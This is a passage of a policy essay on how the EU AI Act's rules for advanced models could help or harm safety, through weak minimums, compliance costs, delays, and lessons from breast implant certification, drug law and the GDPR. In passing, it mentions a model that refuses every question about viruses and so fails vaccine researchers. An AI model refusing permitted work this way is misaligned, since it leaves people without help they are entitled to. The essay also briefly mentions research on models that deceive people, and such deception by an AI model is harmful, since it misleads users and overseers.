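*Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that specific rules give developers no incentive to develop safety practices beyond those the rules contain. The Code of Practice has few such rules because it mostly lets developers set their own acceptance criteria. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, which should rise over time. The danger is greatest where the Code gives a number. For example, a developer that used to give its testers 40 days could cut this to 20 and cite the Code's suggestion as justification.

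If weak rules led developers to stop at a common minimum, their safety frameworks should receive similar scores. SaferAI's scores still varied widely after the duties began to apply. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties.

A weak minimum can also make one company rely on another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a legal assistant. The developer moves first. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. A safer product earns more, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the final level of safety. If the companies split it equally, the equations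 give these results:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| The specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| The model must reach 0.5 and the product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the developer invests in safety because it earns a share of the extra revenue. When the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop investing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum alone. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than with no law. With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by almost a quarter if it is just above 0.375.

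Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue, some weak minimum backfires in this way. They find that the effect is larger when the developer takes the bigger share. They also find that suitable rules for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits, as in the last row, because each company would like the other to invest more but can't trust it to do so unless the law requires it.

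This theoretical result assumes perfect compliance and a measurable level of safety. It still supports the lawmakers' decision to add duties for model developers, because the Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated products built on the models. The problem could return for models below the computing threshold. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that builds a hiring tool on such a model will have heavy duties, while the model's developer will have only the basic ones.

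### Lost opportunity

A law can reduce the pressure for a better one. After the attack on Hugging Face, Commissioner Virkkunen could answer calls for stronger rules by pointing to the AI Act. But without the Act, the members of Parliament who found gaps in it would have had no law to build on, and lawmakers might have taken years to agree on a first text.

The Act also limits what member states can do by themselves. It harmonises national law under Article 114 of the EU treaty, and according to its first recital, it is meant to prevent member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises the restriction. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If France required every developer to get a licence before selling a model with systemic risk, a court would probably find that EU law did not allow this.

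The exceptions are narrow. Member states may protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, adopt stricter rules on some biometric surveillance, and act on national security. The treaty also lets a state introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation, but only if the Commission approves and new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment reveals a problem specific to that state. The risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would hardly qualify as such a problem, since every country faces it.

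Member states may have more freedom to regulate where the Act does not apply. If Article 2(8) excludes the testing of unreleased models, a state could argue that it may regulate such tests itself. However, a French law on testing would mostly affect companies that test models in France, not those in California.

So far, the Act seems to have done little harm by limiting stricter national laws. France, Germany and Italy asked for weaker rules in 2023, and no member state is known to have dropped a stricter law on advanced models because of the Act. The harm could grow if a serious incident made one country want to act before the others were ready.

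### Unequal burden

Suppose Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers from earlier sections, each have half the market. Alder's model causes one unit of risk per use and Birch's causes three, so the average risk per use is two. Under a new law, Alder spends two months on better tests and safeguards and lowers its risk to 0.8. Birch hires consultants to write documents, changes nothing and releases its model at once. If Alder loses more than about 4.5 percentage points of market share to Birch because of its later release, the average risk rises even though Alder's model has become safer.

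Vague duties make this more likely. Gardhouse and colleagues report that nearly 40% of the 106 uses of AI in an expert-led study did not clearly fit the Act's risk categories. A careless company can call an unclear case low-risk and save the money that a careful company might spend on treating it as high-risk. The researchers also find that the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, but doesn't clearly oblige the companies using the systems to put complex oversight measures into practice.

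A law burdens developers only to the extent that it requires more than they already do. Leading developers already tested their models before the Code, and those with the best safety ratings are also among the largest, so their caution has not obviously driven customers away. Unequal compliance becomes a serious problem if the law requires a lot of additional safety work and the Commission can't tell whether developers have done it or only produced the paperwork.

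### The breast implants that passed inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. From 2003, EU law placed breast implants in its highest risk class for medical devices, but a manufacturer did not need a public authority's approval to sell them. It could instead hire a "notified body", an inspector that a member state had authorised to check products against EU rules. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system and so allowed it to put the CE mark on its implants.

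Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, after the French authorities had discovered the fraud. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked for an interpretation of EU law, which the EU's highest court gave in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It distinguished between the inspector's ordinary duties and its duties when something seemed wrong:

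| Always required | Not generally required, but possibly necessary after signs of a problem |
| --- | --- |
| Examine the design file | Visit the factory unannounced |
| Audit the quality system, including at the factory | Examine the implants themselves |
| Carry out periodic inspections | Examine business records |

According to the judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never ordered an inspection of the implants. The Court of Justice held that the inspections were meant to protect patients but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

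French judges found that the signs of a problem had been clear. In its ruling of 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that auditors had seen PIP's orders for raw materials. From 2002 PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. TÜV Rheinland objected that, to notice this, its auditors would have had to separate the gel from seven others in the orders and compare the amounts with production figures, which it said went beyond an ordinary audit.

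The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland was at fault from September 2006 at the latest. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the industrial gel only during audits. The auditors had also played down repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, and TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had grown increasingly close to PIP.

Victims of the PIP breast implants waited a long time for compensation. AP reported in 2018 that a French court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $6.5 million, but an appeals court had overturned the order in 2015 and the case had to be retried. In 2021 another court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The threat of paying damages so many years later gives an inspector little reason to be careful.

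PIP might have committed the same fraud without any inspections, so the case does not prove that certification was worse than nothing. But the French court found that the CE mark inspires trust even outside the EU, and many of the women in the case lived in Venezuela. The mark probably helped PIP sell more implants. The case also shows the other mechanisms, since the inspector did little beyond the required minimum, and PIP saved money that honest competitors had to spend on medical gel.

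The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. The AI Office has an advantage over TÜV Rheinland because developers do not choose or pay it. But developers often choose and pay their external evaluators, who could face the same temptation to overlook problems. The Office can reduce this risk by checking test reports against computing records, much as comparing gel orders with production figures would have exposed PIP.

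### Weak rules as a first step

Weak rules may also make stricter ones possible. An authority with modest powers can hire specialists, collect information and learn which requirements work. When a crisis creates support for a stronger law, the authority already has people who can write and enforce it.

American drug regulation began with a weak law that Congress later strengthened. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to test them. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Inspectors could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. They still recovered most of it, because the 1906 law had given the country a staff of inspectors and chemists. In 1938 Congress required companies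 to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962 it also required them to show that new drugs were effective, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

The history also supports the critics of weak rules. Officials had been asking for a stronger law since 1933, but Congress passed one only after people had died in the 1937 disaster. The United States took 32 years to move from labelling rules to safety tests. AI is changing much faster than medicines did, and its first disaster could be far larger.

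Certification might help until legislation catches up. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certifiers could start work before then because developers already produce much of the necessary evidence, such as test results and incident records. It accepts that certification has little effect unless buyers and governments attach consequences to it. Certification also needs demanding checks. PIP's certificate gave the company access to the European market, but the inspections behind it were too weak.

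The AI Office is already gathering information that could support stricter rules. It receives safety frameworks and Model Reports that no European authority had seen before. The public list of judgements that Martino Lena proposes would also help it spot companies that are consistent outliers.

Keeping the people who learn from this information may be harder. Gardhouse and colleagues put basic pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. If the Office trains specialists who then leave for those companies, the industry will gain more expertise from weak rules than the regulator will.

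### How to tell which is happening

Several developments over the next two years would help to show whether the EU's present rules are a first step or a lasting substitute for better ones:

| What to watch | Sign of a first step | Sign of a lasting substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the Code, due by mid-2027 | Good practice at careful companies becomes a minimum for all | The text stays the same or becomes looser |
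| Enforcement | The AI Office rejects a report that is complete on paper but rests on poor tests | The Office objects only to late or missing documents |
| Response to incidents | Officials identify what the rules missed and propose changes | Officials reply that the existing law is enough |
| Staff | Experienced testers stay and train others | They leave for the companies they supervised |
| Information | The Office publishes what it has learned from comparing developers | The reports stay in its files |

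The most informative sign is enforcement, when officials reject a complete report. Officials can easily promise a review, but to reject a complete report they must be able to find the fault and be willing to defend the decision in court. One such rejection would also make complying only on paper less advantageous, because every developer would have to expect the same scrutiny.

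## How could burdensome rules harm safety?

A burdensome rule can make people less safe by taking time or skilled staff away from work that would have reduced risk more. It can also push developers to work where authorities can't see them, or annoy so many companies that politicians repeal useful rules along with useless ones. Lower profits and slower growth are costs, but they don't by themselves make AI more dangerous.

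### Safety researchers doing paperwork

Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, employs 60 safety researchers, and new duties occupy 12 of them full-time. If their compliance work reduces risk half as much as their earlier research did, Alder loses the equivalent of six researchers, or 10% of its safety work. If the compliance work is twice as useful as the earlier research, perhaps because the law makes Alder run tests it would have skipped, Alder gains the equivalent of 12 researchers.

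The effect on safety therefore depends on what the duty makes these people do. Testing for a neglected danger is probably a good use of their time, but rewriting the same results for a third authority is not. Alder can give some of the writing to lawyers, but only someone who understands a test can explain why its result justifies a release. Hiring more specialists helps Alder but may leave Birch or the AI Office without them.

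Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and the detail in their reports should be proportionate to the risk. These provisions are meant to limit unnecessary work, but a company that fears a fine may still write 300 pages when 30 would be enough, and the AI Office's small staff then have to read them. Developers rarely publish how their safety staff divide their time, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

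### What does compliance cost?

The most quoted figure, 17%, comes from a study of AI systems, not of general-purpose models. For the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a high-risk AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated how much staff time and outside help each planned requirement would take:

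| Requirement | Cost per product |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost, but only for a company that had done none of this work before. After allowing for existing practice and learning over time, Renda and colleagues expected the cost in 2025 to be about 36% lower, or roughly €18,700. They estimated that the global AI industry would pay a total of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, assuming that 10% of products would be high-risk.

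Certification would cost another €16,800 to €23,000 per product. A company without a quality management system, the procedures it uses to control its own work, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The study excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which could be high when a law is vague.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used the same study to reach a much higher figure. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also warned that a small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending, although most AI products are not high-risk and companies already meet some of the requirements.

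CEPS was defending its own work, but its objection to the €31 billion figure is sound. The €400,000 figure is more defensible, because it is roughly the highest cost of creating a quality system and maintaining it for a year, and a small firm without such a system could face that cost.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still repeats the 17% and €400,000 figures, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) says the Act could account for "up to 17%" of an AI system's total cost. Neither figure applies to the duties in Article 55, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models.

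The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does estimate the cost for such models. It used Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation, and not the final Act. For the smallest models it considered, it assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries, plus an external evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. Larger models would need longer tests:

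| Training computation | Investment in the model | Extra compliance cost | Compliance share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and one of its choices keeps the compliance shares low. It counts the full price of the chips as part of the investment, although a developer can rent them. At the rental price used earlier for a run of 10^25 operations, the computation would cost about €10 million. With The Future Society's €41 million for staff, the investment would total about €51 million, and the compliance share would rise from 0.42% to about 1.9%, which is still small.

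The estimate also leaves out costs that could be much larger, such as protecting the weights against professional attackers. Delay could cost even more. In an earlier example, releasing a model two months late costs Alder €100 million in profit, about 100 times as much as the extra staff and tests.

All these figures are rough. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from AEI, an American think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". A small-firm study on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform used four scenarios, basing costs on the size of the AI market in one and on research spending in another.

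### Large and small developers

Suppose a developer needs a compliance team that costs €15 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of turnover for Alder, which has a turnover of €20 billion, but 30% for Cedar, a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. Cedar could manage with a smaller team if it had fewer models, but testing one model for biological dangers takes about as much work whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

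Cedar might respond by cutting its own safety research, keeping its next model below the computing threshold, or selling itself to Alder. The Safety and Security chapter lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, which may include exemptions from some reporting. This relief should reduce Cedar's paperwork but not its testing, because a developer's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous.

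Some researchers expect the cost of computing power to keep small companies out of the strictest class anyway. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes applying the threshold to companies that modify a model using more than 15% of the computation that originally trained it. It estimates that this would cost over $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, which the researchers think only large organisations could afford. Cost is a weaker barrier in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and a well-funded start-up can now rent enough computing power to reach it.

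If heavy rules left only a few large developers, that could help or harm safety. The AI Office could watch three companies more closely than ten, and three could more easily agree to slow down. But a hidden fault in one company's model would affect more products, and the Commission would find it harder to withdraw a model on which a third of Europe's businesses relied. Small companies also develop some of the tools that larger ones use to test and monitor their models.

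### Late fixes and missing defences

A slow assessment can keep a dangerous version of a model in use. Suppose a flaw in Heron, Alder's model, lets criminals break into 50 companies a week, and a new version would reduce that to 10. If Alder has to assess the new version for four weeks before release, criminals break into 160 more companies than if Alder had released it immediately.

The delay could still be worthwhile. If the assessment has a 5% chance of catching a new fault that would otherwise lead to 10,000 break-ins, it prevents an average of 500. If the chance is only 1%, it prevents an average of 100, and releasing the fix immediately would be safer.

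The Code partly deals with this problem, because a narrow fix that only lowers the risk shouldn't require a new full assessment. The difficult case is a new model that fixes an old weakness but is also much more capable, because the developer can't release the fix without the new abilities.

Delaying a model's release also delays defenders. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its software or help a criminal attack it, so a delay protects the hospital from attacks that use the model but leaves its existing flaws unrepaired for longer. European authorities waited months for access to Claude Mythos, mainly because of an American order and negotiations with Anthropic, but a slow European approval procedure could cause the same kind of delay.

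*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that users may gain most of the value of advanced AI while developers keep little. If so, a regulator that counts only developers' lost profit will underestimate the losses from a delay, including those to users such as hospitals.

Safeguards can also be too broad. A model that refuses every question about viruses is no use to someone developing a vaccine. The Safety and Security chapter encourages developers to find methods that lower biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", though it says this precision takes more technical effort.

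### Less information for the authorities

When a developer leaves Europe, the AI Office stops receiving its safety framework and Model Reports and can no longer demand access to its models. Someone abroad could still use those models to attack European companies. Smaller companies with few European customers are more likely to leave than the largest developers, which earn a lot of money in Europe.

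A developer can also stay and arrange its work so that fewer rules apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to avoid as many requirements as possible, while high fines encourage them to obey the letter of the law. For example, a developer might stop training just below the threshold or use its best model only inside its California offices. These steps may be legal, but the AI Office would learn less about the models.

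Fear of fines can make companies less open even when they stay in the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that some experts don't want the UK AI Security Institute to become a regulator, because it might then find it harder to work with developers on safety research. A company may show an adviser a failed experiment that it would hide from a regulator with the power to punish it. The EU's Code says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't rule out the Commission using the report as evidence.

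Burdensome rules could also discourage open research. If a paper about a broken safeguard might help the Commission build a case against a company, the company's lawyers may advise against publishing it. Developers may also stop releasing model weights, since they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Academics who study how models work or deceive people would then lose some of their best material.

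Keeping the weights private is probably worth that loss for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. It is harder to justify for an ordinary model that is far behind the frontier but still above the computing threshold.

### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. They conclude that the law drove out more than a third of the available apps and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

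Many of the missing apps might have become popular. The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's research summary *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can't easily predict which apps people will like, so a rule that discourages new products also prevents some of the best ones. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

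Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR's worldwide reach makes it hard to find unaffected apps for comparison, so other changes in the app store could explain part of the fall. They also found that apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Using a model, they estimate a 32% long-run loss to consumers, not counting the value of better privacy. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been ones that lawmakers wanted to stop.

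Investment seems to have fallen too. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a comparison of European and American start-ups between January 2014 and April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of investment deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by 30.3% for companies up to three years old.

A later working paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated the investors by origin. Deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Those led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but that fall was small enough to be due to chance. Two of the four economists who wrote it acknowledge support from an organisation called Data Catalyst.

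Comparisons with the United States can exaggerate Europe's loss of investment if investors move their money from Europe to the United States. If each has 100 deals a month and ten move, Europe loses 10% of its deals but ends up with 18% fewer than the United States (90 against 110).

The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what rules for advanced AI would do. The GDPR applies to any business that handles personal data, including developers whose apps earn almost nothing, whereas the Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. A leading AI developer is unlikely to abandon a product worth billions to avoid spending a few million euros on tests.

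The effect of uncertainty could carry over to AI, though. Jia and colleagues explain that start-ups depended on large platforms to show them how to comply with the GDPR, and many platforms announced their plans only around the day it took effect. A start-up that builds on Alder's model may similarly have to wait for Alder's lawyers to work out how to comply. Investors who can't tell whether a company will face the strictest duties may also invest elsewhere, and some of the companies they pass over might have made tools for testing AI. The link to safety is an inference, since the GDPR studies measured only apps and investment.

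### The queue for medical certificates

Medical devices offer more direct evidence that a safety law can harm the people it protects. In 2017, after the scandal over PIP's breast implants, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation. It required better clinical evidence from manufacturers and set stricter conditions for the notified bodies that inspect riskier devices. It also covered devices already on the market, so thousands of products needed new certificates at about the same time.

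There were too few inspectors. According to a Commission survey reported by MedTech Dive, 22,793 certificates issued under the old law were still valid in October 2022. Manufacturers had to replace them by May 2024 at the latest to keep selling the devices. In 2023, the EU avoided a possible shortage by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices such as implants, and to the end of 2028 for many others such as syringes. EUbusiness notes that the substance of the requirements did not change.

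The queue remained long. By October 2025, manufacturers had submitted 33,175 applications and received 17,549 certificates, according to a trade guide that cites a Commission survey (Chen, 2026, *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027*). Some of the other applications may have been withdrawn or refused.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that the stricter rules were starting to make devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost. Some innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain, which left patients less protected. The extensions also let manufacturers keep selling older devices for several more years without the new evidence. A shortage of inspectors can therefore delay the benefits of a stricter rule.

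The present rules for advanced AI don't create such a queue, because a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. But a licensing law could create one. If an authority could assess 10 models a year and developers submitted 15, 10 models would be waiting after two years, and the next applicant would have to wait a year for its turn. The authority would then have to delay useful models or assess them less carefully.

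The current shortage of qualified evaluators leads to missing checks instead of late releases, because the Code excuses developers that search properly and find none. Some high-risk AI systems do need an outside inspector, known as a notified body, and Renda and colleagues warned in 2021 that qualified ones were in extremely short supply. The medical example supports training evaluators before lawmakers require their approval.

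### Draghi and the industry's critics

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness in September 2024. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it produces too few successful technology companies. According to Jia and colleagues, he blamed a weak venture capital market and the burden of regulation on young, innovative firms. Legal writers such as Teichmann have since discussed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in light of the debate Draghi started.

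Draghi's complaint may matter for safety. If engineers and companies leave Europe, the AI Office has fewer local experts to hire, and European governments depend more on foreign models they don't control. Some AI companies, including Meta and xAI, go further and criticize the model rules themselves as unclear or harmful to innovation.

But the model rules can't have caused much of the gap that Draghi describes. Jia and colleagues report that yearly venture capital investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, there have been 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion and 11 European ones. This gap opened long before duties for model developers began in August 2025, and most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American. In September 2025, Draghi himself called for a pause in applying the AI Act's next stage, the rules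 for high-risk systems, rather than the model rules.

Defenders of the model rules reply that leading developers say they already do most of what the law requires. The Future Society made this point about Parliament's draft in 2023, and OpenAI has since made a similar claim about its own work. If that is true, the extra burden on these companies should be small.

If a company already does everything the law requires, complying costs it little, but the law also prevents little harm. Defenders of the law who give this reply therefore can't also claim that it makes that company much safer. A company that objects that the duties would force it to change a great deal should explain which tests or protections it currently leaves out.

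A duty can still do more good than harm if it adds little work for careful companies and makes careless ones do more. That works best for duties such as running a test or protecting the weights, which a careful company already does. But to prove compliance, even the most careful developer has to write a new report if its existing documents don't satisfy the AI Office.

### When a backlash removes useful rules

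Politicians who promise to cut regulation are more likely to cut the rules that provoke the most complaints, or to postpone a whole group at once, than to examine each duty and keep the ones that work. The Omnibus, for example, delayed human oversight duties for high-risk systems along with the related paperwork, even though good oversight might prevent accidents.

Complaints about other parts of the AI Act could weaken its rules for model developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too much on rules for the uses of AI can burden firms throughout the economy. Thousands of firms that build or use hiring software have more votes and local influence than ten AI developers. If those firms persuade politicians that the whole Act is a mistake, Article 55 could be repealed too, even though it never applied to those firms.

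So far this hasn't happened, since the Omnibus left the duties of model developers in place. Lawmakers can also simplify a law more selectively. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* draws on interviews with 15 people and a workshop with companies and civil society groups to find changes that would make the Act easier to follow without weakening its protection.

The Commission could do the same for the model rules before the complaints grow. For instance, it could accept one report for both the EU and California where both require the same information, and confirm in writing that a developer can release a narrow safety fix without a new full assessment. Either change would save developers time without removing any tests.
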